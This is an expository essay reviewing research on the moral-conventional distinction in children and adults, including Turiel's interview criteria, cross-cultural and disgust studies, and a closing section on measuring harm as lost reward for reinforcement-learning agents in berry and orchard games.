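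Both theories imply that young children have a single idea of wrongness, which covers hitting and pajamas and splits in two only later. Turiel, who had been Kohlberg's student, suspected that the two ideas were separate from early on. If a teacher permits both acts, a child who equates wrong with forbidden or punished should find both acceptable, while a child with a separate idea of morality should change her mind only about the pajamas.

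### The interview

Turiel based his questions on philosophers' definitions of morality. R. M. Hare had proposed that moral rules are universalizable, meaning that they contain no names of particular people or places. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Turiel turned this claim about language into a prediction about people, the criterion of generality. A child who thinks it morally wrong to push somebody off a swing at her own school should think it equally wrong at other schools, in the past and in the future. Turiel based the criterion of authority independence on Alan Gewirth's idea that nobody can escape a moral obligation by appealing to an institution's practices.

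The interviewer tells the child a short story about a familiar misdeed, often with pictures, and then asks a series of questions. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* uses hitting and calling a teacher by her first name as examples. The full set of questions is below, with the answers Turiel's theory predicts for these two acts.

| Question | Hitting a classmate | Calling the teacher by her first name |
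|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said it was okay? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong if the school had no rule about it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country that allows it? | Yes | No |
| Would it have been wrong long ago, if people allowed it then? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts | It's against the rules |

The answers to the first five questions are the criterion judgments. Turiel classifies a child's judgment as moral if she considers the act wrong whatever those in charge say and wherever it happens, and as conventional if she considers it wrong only where a rule or an authority forbids it. Researchers sort the answers to the last question separately. Under the scheme in *Young Children's Moral Judgments, Justifications, and Emotion Attributions in Peer Relationship Contexts* (Smetana and Ball, 2017), "It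 made her cry" is a moral reason and "He'll get in trouble" is a conventional one.

Studies word their questions differently, and not every version tests the same thing. *Development of Moral Cognition* (Forbes, Kaufman and Killen, 2024) describes interviews in which researchers test authority independence by asking whether an act is wrong even if no parent or teacher saw it. But an unseen act can still break a rule, so a child who says it is wrong to wear pajamas in secret might not be making a moral judgment. Asking whether the act would be wrong if an authority allowed it is a stronger test, because permission removes the rule as well as the likely punishment.

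Who gives permission also matters. Nobes and Pawson, in *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, interviewed 129 children aged four to nine and found that they considered conventions invented by adults less alterable than those invented by children. A child who refuses to let a classmate change the dress code may simply think that changing it is the teacher's job. Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues, in *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*, told 95 children, from preschool to third grade, that a mother permitted an act and a teacher prohibited it, or the reverse, and asked which of them a child should obey.

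### Form and content

The criteria are formal, because they concern what would change a judgment and place no limits on its subject. If a child insisted that wearing pajamas to school was wrong everywhere, even if the teacher allowed it, her judgment would count as moral. Turiel also claimed that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights, while conventions help people coordinate. This claim about content predicts which acts will meet the formal criteria, and it could be false even if the criteria are sound. Studies in other cultures and studies of disgust have challenged the claim.

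The criteria also need a defence, because the philosophers Turiel borrowed from never agreed on what makes a judgment moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not try to settle their dispute. Some later authors have defended him by comparing moral judgment to gold. Chemists started from obvious samples of gold, found the properties they shared, and used those properties to define it. Similarly, if judgments about obvious wrongs such as hitting are reliably both authority-independent and general, these two features may define a real psychological kind.

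This defence works only if the features also occur together in less obvious cases, and they don't always. In 1993, Larry Nucci and Turiel reported that orthodox Jewish children judged various breaches of religious rules wrong whatever an authority said, but not wrong for everyone. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) reports further exceptions among offences more serious than schoolyard ones.

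### Why punishment is not a criterion

Turiel and his collaborators, known as social domain theorists, sometimes ask how much punishment an offender deserves, but they do not use the answer to classify a judgment as moral or conventional, because people punish breaches of both kinds of rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Smetana, Jambon and Ball as saying that all rule violations are "by definition, unacceptable, wrong, and punishable". Turiel therefore did not adopt the proposal, made by some philosophers who tried to define morality, that social sanctions such as the reproach of neighbours are a mark of moral rules.

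The criteria also do not depend on how bad an act seems. Killen and Smetana point out that people also speak of good and bad ways to brush one's teeth or do algebra, so a strong judgment does not have to be a moral one. A school might suspend a pupil for a serious breach of the dress code and only scold one who shoves a classmate, but the heavier penalty would not make the dress code a moral rule.

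Smetana and Ball asked 160 children, nearly all aged four to nine, for both criterion judgments and ratings of deserved punishment. The stories involved hitting or shoving, teasing or excluding, and unequal sharing, and the victim was a friend, an acquaintance, a disliked classmate or a bully. The children thought that an offender deserved less punishment when the victim was a bully than when the victim was a disliked classmate (2.05 against 2.44 on a scale from 1 to 3). The criterion judgments did not differ significantly between victims. This is only weak evidence that the two measures capture different things, because the difference in criterion judgments narrowly missed significance and the four kinds of victim came in the same order on both measures. The case for excluding punishment from the criteria therefore depends mainly on the argument that all violations are punishable.

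That argument also applies to artificial agents. If agents in the orchard fined theft more heavily than breaking the hat rule, the fines would show how strongly they enforced each rule, but not whether they would still treat theft as wrong if no rule forbade it.

### What children answer

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers conducted many of these interviews, using clear examples such as unprovoked hitting and chewing gum in class. Judith Smetana's 1981 study of preschoolers was among the first. The answers overwhelmingly fitted Turiel's predictions. Later studies found the same pattern in adults, in people of various nationalities and religions, and in children with developmental disorders, including autism. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in which preschoolers show an emerging capacity for moral judgment.

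According to Forbes and colleagues, children begin to distinguish moral rules from conventions at about three and do so more firmly as they approach four. In a simplified interview, even two-year-olds judged moral and conventional violations differently. In another study, which followed children aged two and a half to four for a year, their grasp of authority independence increased significantly. The parts of the distinction may not all develop together. Killen and Smetana note that very young children may understand that an authority can allow a breach of convention before they understand that people can change the convention itself.

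Permission does affect how children judge harmful acts, though. Smetana and Ball had children rate each act on a scale from −2 (very good) through 0 ("just ok") to 2 (very bad). The children then rated each act twice more, once supposing that the teacher allowed it and once supposing that the school had no rule about it, in either order. The last column combines the two later ratings.

| Act | First rating | With permission or without a rule |
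|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1.59 | 0.85 |
| Psychological harm | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Unequal sharing | 1.23 | 0.49 |

On average, the children still considered the acts bad, as authority independence requires. But the ratings fell by about half, so authority independence looks more like a matter of degree than the interview's yes-or-no answers suggest. The study did not include conventional violations, so it cannot show whether permission would have changed ratings of those more.

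Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 30 American four-year-olds about four harmful acts, such as hitting or tearing up another child's picture, and four conventional violations, such as wearing pajamas to school. Whenever a child called an act bad, the experimenters asked whether it would be okay if the teacher said it was. The children said no 70 percent of the time for the harmful acts and 64 percent of the time for the conventional violations, a surprisingly small difference that was not statistically significant.

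This result does not fit Turiel's prediction, and an earlier study of four-year-olds by Yucel and colleagues produced a similar one. The result doesn't fit Kohlberg's theory either, because children who equated wrong with punished should have accepted the teacher's permission for both kinds of act. One possible reason is that young children who have just called something bad may be reluctant to take it back. The children rated the harmful acts as more serious than the conventional violations, so they saw some difference, but seriousness is not one of Turiel's criteria. The larger body of research still favours an early distinction, though the permission question seems less reliable at age four than the reviews suggest.

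### Rules that protect oneself

Prudential rules protect the welfare of the person who follows them. Marie Tisak and Turiel compared children's ideas about these rules with their ideas about moral rules, which protect the welfare of others. *Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives* draws the same distinction between prudential and moral norms. For example, a rule against jumping off a high swing is prudential, while a rule against pushing somebody else off is moral, even if both falls are equally painful.

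Moral and prudential judgments differ in the reasons behind them. In Smetana and Ball's scheme, a reason that concerns the actor's own health or safety is prudential, and one that concerns another person's welfare is moral. Preschoolers rate both kinds of violation as more serious than breaches of convention, so judgments of seriousness do not separate the two. The formal criteria may not separate them either. A child could reasonably say that eating a poisonous berry is a bad idea even if a teacher allows it, and even in another country, because the berry would still be poisonous.

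The taboo on pink berries was also prudential, so even if agents had learned to avoid the berries regardless of the taboo, they would have shown prudence rather than a moral distinction. A test of the moral–conventional distinction needs an act that harms someone else.

### From a victim's pain to a rule

Turiel also tried to explain how children arrive at moral judgments. In his main example, a nursery-school child who wants a swing pushes another child off it and hits him. Turiel argued that a child who watches this can work out that it is wrong without hearing a rule or copying anyone. She sees that the victim is in pain, connects this with pain she has felt, and considers why the aggressor did it. Then she imagines the same scene without the push, finds that outcome better, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other. The lesson is more vivid if she is the victim. Turiel's position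 is called constructivism because the child constructs the rule from experience.

The order in which children recognize different wrongs gives this account some support. If visible pain is the starting point, children should recognize physical harm first. Forbes and colleagues report that moral judgments about physical harm emerge by three, and those about psychological harm only at around five or six. Unfair sharing, which leaves no visible injury, also seems less serious to young children. In the study by Yucel and colleagues, four-year-olds considered taking more chalk than another child about as bad as breaking a convention, and telling them that both children had worked equally hard to fetch the chalk made no difference. In earlier research, unfairness seemed worse to children when experimenters pointed out its harmful effects, for instance by mentioning that the victim was sad.

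However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several steps of the account unexplained. Turiel does not say how the child knows which motives justify a push, or why she prefers that a stranger not be hurt. Her conclusion that people ought not to hit does not follow logically from that preference, so she must either rely on some further premise or make a kind of inference that Turiel does not describe. Even if she concludes that hitting is wrong, it is unclear why she would still think so when a teacher permits it.

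The orchard agents have no such preference, because nothing in their rewards connects being robbed with robbing others. The child in Turiel's account makes this connection at the start, and most of the later steps depend on it.

Interviews cannot show that children reach their judgments in this way. By three, most children have been hit and have seen others hurt, but they have also heard adults forbid hitting and explain that it hurts. Shaun Nichols gives a larger role to emotion and to rules learned from other people. Adults may also forbid hitting sooner and more firmly than teasing, which could explain why children recognize physical harm early. A better test would use a harmful act that no adult had mentioned to the child, such as pressing a button on an unfamiliar toy when doing so spoils another child's game. If children judged this wrong whatever the adult in charge said, they could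 not simply be repeating a rule about that act, though they might still be applying a general rule against upsetting others.

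## Whether harm explains the human distinction

If a child thinks hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, something about hitting itself must matter to her. Turiel believed it was harm, injustice or the violation of rights. If he was right, people should give moral answers to his questions whenever they believe an act involves one of these, and conventional answers about every other breach of a rule. Critics have looked for exceptions to both predictions by studying harmless acts that people condemn in the same way as hitting, and cruel acts that people excuse when somebody in charge allows them.

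### Condemning acts that seem to hurt nobody

In 1987, Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared orthodox Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups said it was wrong for a man to kick a dog sleeping on the road, and treated this as a moral matter. The Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Hindus considered both serious offences and answered the follow-up questions much as they had for the dog. They treated very few offences as conventional.

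Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups disagreed about the facts, not about what makes an act immoral. Shweder himself had reported the local belief that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. People also believed that fish was a "hot" food that might arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Someone who holds these beliefs would see both the son's and the widow's acts as harmful.

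The reply is plausible for these two cases, but a researcher who searches hard enough can probably find some belief about bad consequences behind almost any taboo. To test the theory, researchers have to ask the participants themselves whether anyone was hurt.

In 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias presented people in Brazil and the United States with stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In one, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. After each story, the researchers asked whether anyone was hurt, and how. People in Recife, a poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral violations than people in Philadelphia, and people in the wealthier Brazilian city of Porto Alegre fell in between. But social class made a much larger difference than location.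 In all three cities, poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat the acts as moral violations.

This study's weak point is how it identified moral answers. Haidt and colleagues asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong in a country where people did it often. Turiel does not count answers about punishment as evidence of a moral judgment, and neither question tests whether the act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, counts the result as evidence of authority independence, but these questions could show only generality.

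Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues corrected this in studies of Mongolian (2016) and Chinese (2020) participants. The stories included using the national flag to clean a toilet and defecating in a Buddhist temple. The researchers asked whether the act harmed anyone, as Haidt had, and then asked questions close to Turiel's. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they had called harmless.

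This is the strongest cross-cultural evidence against Turiel's claim about content. It is not conclusive, because Turiel's definition covers rights as well as harm. A participant could say that nobody was harmed and still think the man in the temple had violated the worshippers' rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open and calls for more studies of this quality.

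Turiel had found a similar exception among American students. In 1991, he, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked high school and college students about incest, among other subjects. Many said that it was wrong, even in other countries and regardless of the law. They typically justified this by appealing to custom, or to what was psychologically, biologically or religiously normal, rather than to harm. These were moral judgments by Turiel's criteria, but he and his co-authors reserved the word "moral" for judgments about clear cases of harm or unfairness. If researchers never call a judgment moral when harm is missing, no experiment can show that moral judgments sometimes concern something else.

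### Disgust at the dinner table

Shaun Nichols proposed that emotion explains the pattern. In his theory, children learn all their rules from other people, but rules against acts that upset the children gain a special status. Seeing somebody suffer is upsetting, so rules against harm belong to this group. Rules against disgusting behaviour should belong to it too, even if the behaviour hurts nobody.

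Nichols tested this in 2002 with a story about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking from it. He asked participants whether this would be acceptable if the hosts had told everyone they could spit in their food or drink. Their answers resembled those about one child hitting another more than those about pajamas, but the reasons they gave concerned disgust, not harm. In a second experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about how easily they felt disgust. Those with higher scores considered the spitting more serious and were less willing to let the hosts decide.

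Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated Nichols's experiment in 2009 and asked participants whether the spitting affected anyone, which Nichols had not done. Seventy-one percent said it did, because the other guests had to watch. These participants were more likely than the others to say that Bill shouldn't spit even with permission.

Royzman and colleagues then gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story, so that the story could not influence their answers. Disgust scores no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong without a norm against it, or in a country that accepted it, but ratings of harm did. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) add in *When Sentimental Rules Collide* that harm, in a broad sense, was also the best predictor of how people judged sibling incest. This suggests that the students in Turiel's study may have believed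 incest was harmful without giving that as their reason.

These results seriously weaken the evidence for Nichols's theory, but they do not prove that harm causes the judgments. People who are already sure that Bill did wrong may look for a victim to justify their judgment. A better experiment would change the harm but keep the disgusting act the same, for example by having Bill spit in his glass alone at home.

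Some findings about generality also don't fit Nichols's theory. In his own study, American children said the disgusting acts would be wrong elsewhere, but college students did not, even though they thought the host's permission made no difference. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about funerals at which people ate parts of their dead relatives. 74 percent found this acceptable in foreign cultures, and 56 percent among a group in Northern California. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that the thought of eating the dead disgusted these adults. If it did, disgust did not lead most of them to judge the practice wrong everywhere.

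### Harm that depends on a rule

The upset guests are also a problem for Turiel. If upsetting onlookers counts as harm, almost any breach of convention can be harmful. A mourner who wears pajamas to a funeral, for example, may hurt the family deeply. Harm alone would then not distinguish a moral violation such as hitting from a conventional one such as wearing pajamas to a funeral.

Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin addressed this in 2014 by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Intrinsic harm is what an act would do even if no rule or custom forbade it. Torturing a puppy would hurt the puppy even if everyone in the community thought it was fine. Rule-dependent harm exists only because people follow or care about a rule. Wearing pajamas to a funeral would not hurt the family if nobody minded pajamas at funerals. On this view, people give moral answers about acts they believe are intrinsically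 harmful. *Representations of moral violations* finds the same idea in Turiel's early work, though researchers have discussed it less than the criterion judgments.

Rule-dependent harm can be serious. Driving on the left can kill people, but only where others drive on the right. Planting red berries in a blue field also does rule-dependent harm, whereas theft in the orchard leaves the victim short of apples whatever rules the others enforce.

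The distinction also helps to interpret the earlier cases. The Hindus in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would arouse the widow whether or not her neighbours had a rule about it, so they could reasonably regard the danger as intrinsic. The disgust of Bill's fellow guests probably depends on customs they have followed since childhood, which a host cannot cancel with an announcement. A participant who says that Bill should not spit even with permission may therefore be thinking of guests who would still feel sick. To test this, researchers would have to ask about a society in which nobody had ever minded spitting.

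Answering such a question takes some effort, because a person must imagine a world with different customs and work out who would still be hurt. Royzman and colleagues therefore gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People with lower scores were more likely to say that acts such as wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow them.

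Royzman and colleagues suggest that this may explain the class differences in Haidt's study. Poverty can impair performance on cognitive tasks, so poorer participants may have had more trouble with the hypothetical questions rather than different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly urges caution, because Royzman's team did not compare richer and poorer people. And if every moral answer about a harmless act can be dismissed as a failure to think the question through, no such answer would ever count against Turiel's theory. Researchers would need to show separately that a participant had misunderstood, for example by asking her to describe how people in the imagined culture would react.

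### Excusing acts that clearly hurt someone

Until 2007, nearly all the harmful acts in this research were ones that children might commit in a schoolyard, such as pulling hair. This was true even of a study of psychopathic murderers in prison. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know whether people would respond the same way to more serious acts by adults. They recruited 1,635 adults over the internet and gave each person two versions of one story. In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy. The law and her principal forbid spanking in the first version and allow it in the second. Half of the story pairs reversed this order.

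Kelly and colleagues report the share of participants who found each act acceptable. The last column uses their figures to estimate how many of those who objected to an act when the rules forbade it still objected when the rules allowed it. The estimate assumes that nobody approved of an act only when it was against the rules.

| Act | OK if allowed | OK if forbidden | Objectors who still object if it is allowed |
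|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% | 46% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% | 56% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% | 59% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% | 83% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% | 86% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% | 90% |

Permission made a significant difference to participants' answers in all six cases, which Kelly and colleagues take as evidence that harmful acts do not reliably produce moral answers. But in five of the six, most of those who objected to the act when it was forbidden seem to have still objected when it was permitted. The forbidden versions also add a second offence, since the teacher who spanks the boy breaks the law and disobeys her principal. A participant who sees nothing wrong with spanking might still object to that.

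Two further stories varied the time or place. Many participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was small for slavery, which 11 percent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent accepted in the American South.

Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that many participants saw these harms as justified because they served as punishment or military training. *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (Piazza and Sousa, 2016) defends a narrower version of Turiel's claim, in which people judge a harmful act to be wrong everywhere, whatever an authority says, if they believe it is unjust and violates somebody's basic rights.

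Daniel Fessler and colleagues had already run a study that could test this version. The study, reported in 2015, covered seven societies, five of them small-scale, and used acts that are hard to justify, such as rape, theft and a man beating his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that an important person had approved of it, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away. According to Stich, people in all seven societies judged the acts less harshly when they were distant in time or place. Approval by an authority had a significant effect in four of the societies.

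Fessler and colleagues call this "moral parochialism". They argue that moral condemnation evolved because it helped people manage their reputations and relationships in their own communities, so distant events should trouble people less.

Piazza and Sousa reanalyzed the same data, counting how often people who had called an act bad still called it bad the second time.

| Change to the story | Lowest society | Highest society |
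|---|---|---|
| An authority approved | 86% | 98% |
| It happened long ago | 77% | 97% |
| It happened far away | 83% | 98% |

They suggest that some participants who changed their minds may have assumed the authority knew more about the case, such as why the man had hit his wife. This remains a guess, because the study did not measure whether participants still considered the act unjust.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only that people would condemn such acts less, not that people would accept them. On average across the societies, participants who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one for acts long ago and eleven to one for acts far away. When they reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", the researchers still found the effect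 in six of the seven societies.

Those ratios may overstate the effect. Anyone who first answered "extremely bad" could only repeat that answer or give a milder one, so even careless answering would produce more softening than hardening. But careless answering would not explain why distance softened judgments more than authority did, so some of the effect is probably real. Permission also softened the ratings of Smetana and Ball's younger participants, but on average it did not reverse them.

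Turiel's criterion is whether an act would still be wrong, not whether it would be equally wrong, so Piazza and Sousa's count matters more for his theory than the change in severity. By that standard, judgments about clear injustice are largely independent of authority, time and place, in both small-scale societies and California. The criterion is much less reliable for harms that many people consider justified.

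### Whether the criteria belong together

Even if harm does not explain every moral answer, the answers might still form a natural group. The comparison of moral judgment to gold requires only that authority independence and generality reliably occur together.

The philosopher Victor Kumar developed this idea in 2015. As Stich describes it, Kumar drops the requirement that people justify a moral judgment by appealing to harm. He proposes that people treat a moral wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. "Objective" here means that if two people disagree about whether something is wrong, at least one of them must be mistaken. Kumar holds that the human mind is organized so that these four features tend to occur together.

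Dropping harm from the definition removes many of the counterexamples. In 1987, for instance, Mordecai Nisan reported that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel thought mixed bathing was wrong everywhere and regardless of authority, and thought the same about calling a teacher by his first name. This is an anomaly on Turiel's definition, but on Kumar's the children may have regarded as moral some rules that other people regard as conventions.

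Other findings still count against Kumar's view, because they show that the features he keeps don't always occur together. Nichols's college students judged spitting wrong whatever the host said, but not wrong everywhere. The orthodox Jewish children in Nucci and Turiel's study judged breaches of religious rules in the same way. Stich argues that there are too many such cases for the features to form a natural cluster. He co-authored both the 2007 and the 2015 studies of harmful acts, and acknowledges that he is not an impartial judge of the criticisms of them.

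Stich also makes three objections to Kumar's additions. Findings conflict on whether people treat morality as objective, and the answers vary with the issue and the participant's age. The studies of objectivity did not measure the other three features, so they cannot show that all four occur together. Seriousness is a poor mark of morality, since participants in Turiel's own research considered it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than for someone to steal an eraser.

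Evidence from children supports the third objection. In an unpublished 2002 study, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites at second hand, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker chose moral and conventional violations that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish the two kinds by whether they depended on a rule. This suggests that in ordinary studies, seriousness may explain part of the difference that researchers attribute to morality. But Yucel and colleagues' results with four-year-olds suggest that seriousness and authority independence do not always go together, even for familiar schoolyard offences.

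Kumar could answer that the four features can tend to occur together despite many exceptions. Stich doubts that saying they "usually" do has a clear meaning, because nobody can list and count all possible violations. Researchers could still give the claim a definite meaning by drawing a large and varied sample of rules from several societies, asking the same people about all four features, and measuring how closely the answers are associated. The sample would have to include offences that this research has hardly ever covered, such as blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead and marrying a cousin. Stich knew of no study that had tested all four features.

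Such research begins with clear examples, which are also harder to choose for moral judgments than they were for gold. Stich cites a study in which American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people disagreed markedly about which judgments were moral judgments.

The evidence supports some parts of Turiel's account much better than others. Many studies have found that people distinguish unprovoked hitting from breaches of a dress code, and people who think an act hurts somebody are less willing to let an authority excuse it. The Mongolian and Chinese results cast doubt on the claim that only harm, injustice or violated rights can have this effect. The claim that generality and authority independence form a single natural kind has even weaker support, because researchers have mostly tested it on a narrow set of childhood offences.

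Stich expects psychologists to find several kinds of judgment where they now see one, and Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys research that has led many to doubt that moral judgment is a distinctive kind. If they are right, the question of whether a rule about food is a moral rule would have no correct answer. Researchers could still ask whether people would follow the rule if everyone in charge dropped it, and whether they would expect strangers to follow it too.

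## Reduced reward as a stand-in for harm

The usual proxy for harm to a learning agent is a fall in return. An act harms agent *j* if *j*'s expected return is lower than it would have been without the act. Researchers can test whether people's moral answers depend on harm by asking them whether anyone was hurt. A berry-eating agent cannot answer that question, and it has no health or property apart from what the designer writes into the game, so only its reward can go up or down.

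If *a* is the act and $\bar{a}$ is what the acting agent would otherwise have done, the harm to *j* is

$$H_j(a) = \mathbb{E}[G^j \mid \bar{a}] - \mathbb{E}[G^j \mid a]$$

Here $G^j$ is *j*'s return from that moment on. A positive value is a harm, and a negative value is a benefit. The acting agent can be *j* itself, in which case it harms only itself.

### Compared with what

Suppose a single berry, worth 4 points, lies between agents A and B, and no other berries will grow. A is one step away and B is two steps away. If we ignore discounting, the outcome depends on A.

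| What A does | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|
| Eats the berry | 4 | 0 |
| Waits | 0 | 4 |

B has no points before A eats the berry and none afterwards, so comparing before with after reveals no harm. B is worse off only compared with what would have happened if A had waited.

This is the idea behind the counterfactual comparative account of harm, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition and turn it into a formula that a machine-learning system could use. They compare each act with a default action, because "without it" is often ambiguous. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient compared with standard care, but not compared with no treatment.

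Whether A harms B by eating the berry also depends on the default. If the default is to wait, A harms B by 4 points when it eats. If the default is to eat, A does no harm by eating and benefits B by 4 points by waiting. Richens and colleagues use the example of Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She harms him if she is a shop clerk and he has paid for them, but merely fails to benefit him if she owes him nothing. They consider the freedom to choose a default an advantage, since a medicine's effectiveness also depends on what it is compared with.

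This freedom is also a risk for a study of moral and conventional rules. Alice's duty to hand over the clubs comes from rules about buying and selling. If experimenters based the default on who was entitled to the berry, their measure of harm would depend on a rule, and they could no longer use it to test whether agents treat harm differently from rule-breaking. They can avoid this by choosing one default before training, such as standing still for a step, and using it for every act and every group.

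### Harm that averages hide

An act can harm someone without lowering the average outcome. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
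| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments raise survival from 50 to 80 percent, so a comparison of averages cannot distinguish them. Richens and colleagues instead compare the two outcomes for each patient and count only the losses:

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\bar{a}} - U_a)\big]$$

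$U_a$ is how well off the patient is after the act, and $U_{\bar{a}}$ is how well off the same patient would have been under the default. Swapping the two in the formula for expected harm gives the expected benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average of $U_a$ minus the average of $U_{\bar{a}}$. This is 30 percentage points for both treatments (30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 for treatment 2).

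The same can happen with berries. Suppose that B, left alone, would find a 4-point berry in half of the episodes. A kicks the berry to a random spot, where B again finds it half of the time, regardless of whether it would have found it before. B's expected return is 2 points either way, so $H_B$ is zero. But in a quarter of the episodes, B misses a berry that it would have eaten, so the expected harm is 1 point. In another quarter, B eats a berry that it would have missed, and this equal benefit offsets the harm in $H_B$.

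Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so the formula normally requires a causal model that researchers may not have. A simulation provides that model, so experimenters can save the game just before the act, then run it once with the act and once with the default, using the same random draws both times.

They still have to decide how other agents may react in the second run, where A leaves the berry. Suppose that a third agent, C, would have eaten it instead. B then gets nothing in either run, so A appears to have done no harm. By this measure, no single theft from an orchard full of thieves would harm anyone, because another thief would have taken the same fruit.

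Richens and colleagues discuss a human version in which Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so. They calculate the direct harm by keeping Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so that in the comparison nobody robs Bob. In another case, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Here they let Eve's behaviour change and conclude that Alice did not harm him. The two cases can have the same causal structure, so the formula doesn't determine which calculation is appropriate, and a person has to judge. Experimenters with agents would do well to report harm both ways.

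### Who loses in the berry experiment

Berries were so plentiful in Köster and colleagues' experiment that an agent who ate some left almost as many for the others. If we don't count fines, the proxy classifies the main acts as follows.

| Act | Who is worse off | Can others earn points by punishing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eating the poisonous pink berry | The eater | Yes, if the group has rules |
| Eating the harmless teal berry | Nobody | Yes, under the silly rule |
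| Firing the beam at another agent | The target, and the shooter if the target is unmarked | No |

The rule against pink berries is prudential by this measure too, since only the eater loses reward. An agent can directly harm another only by firing the beam, and no rule forbids that. So an agent that disliked reducing others' rewards would have a reason to stop punishing, but no similar reason to avoid pink berries.

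Hitting an unmarked agent is the closest thing in the experiment to hitting a classmate for no reason. The agents learned to avoid it, but each such shot also lost the shooter 20 points. That penalty is enough to explain why they stopped, whether or not the target's loss mattered to them.

Whether a hit counts as harm also depends on the period over which experimenters measure the return. A hit comes too late to prevent the poisoning it punishes, so within an episode it only harms the target. Over all of training, it may help the target learn to avoid pink berries, so it could count as a benefit.

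### One signal for harm and punishment

In the orchard, the victim of a theft loses 2 apples and a thief who is caught is fined 3. If harm is measured by reward alone, the fine is the greater harm. The learning algorithm receives both losses as negative numbers, and only the surrounding events can show that the first was a wrong and the second a response to a wrong.

The overlap can make a silly rule look prudential. Once punishment is likely enough, eating a teal berry lowers the eater's expected return, so the proxy counts it as self-harm. Experimenters can correct this by switching off punishment in both runs of the comparison. Eating a teal berry then harms nobody, while eating a pink one still poisons the eater. The corrected comparison comes close to the distinction that research on people draws between intrinsic and rule-dependent harm.

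People do not treat every loss as a wrong either. Jambon and Smetana (2014) point out that hurting someone on purpose may be justified if it prevents greater harm, as in self-defence. A measure of lost reward would record the attacker's injury but not why the defender caused it.

One repair is to study only victims that have broken no rule. If A takes apples from such an agent, the loss cannot be a deserved fine. This is a good way to choose test cases, but it would be a poor definition of harm. If a loss counted as harm only when the victim had obeyed the rules, changing the rules would change which acts were harmful, so experimenters could not vary harm and rules separately.

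### Losses that others cannot see

If A robs B while C watches, C may see apples change hands, but B's loss isn't part of C's reward. In the berry experiment, agents could see who had broken a taboo but not who was poisoned. Children on a playground are in nearly the opposite position, because they can see a victim cry but a broken rule leaves no visible mark.

Designers can make distress visible, but agents may not respond to it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents that had to keep their own energy close to a target level. Each agent's reward depended on its drive *D*, which measures how far its energy was from the target:

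$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

β is a scaling constant, so an agent earned reward by reducing its drive. In one game, an agent could fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a trapped partner. Some agents could observe the partner's energy. For others, the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, so that the partner's hunger lowered the agent's reward. A third group had both.

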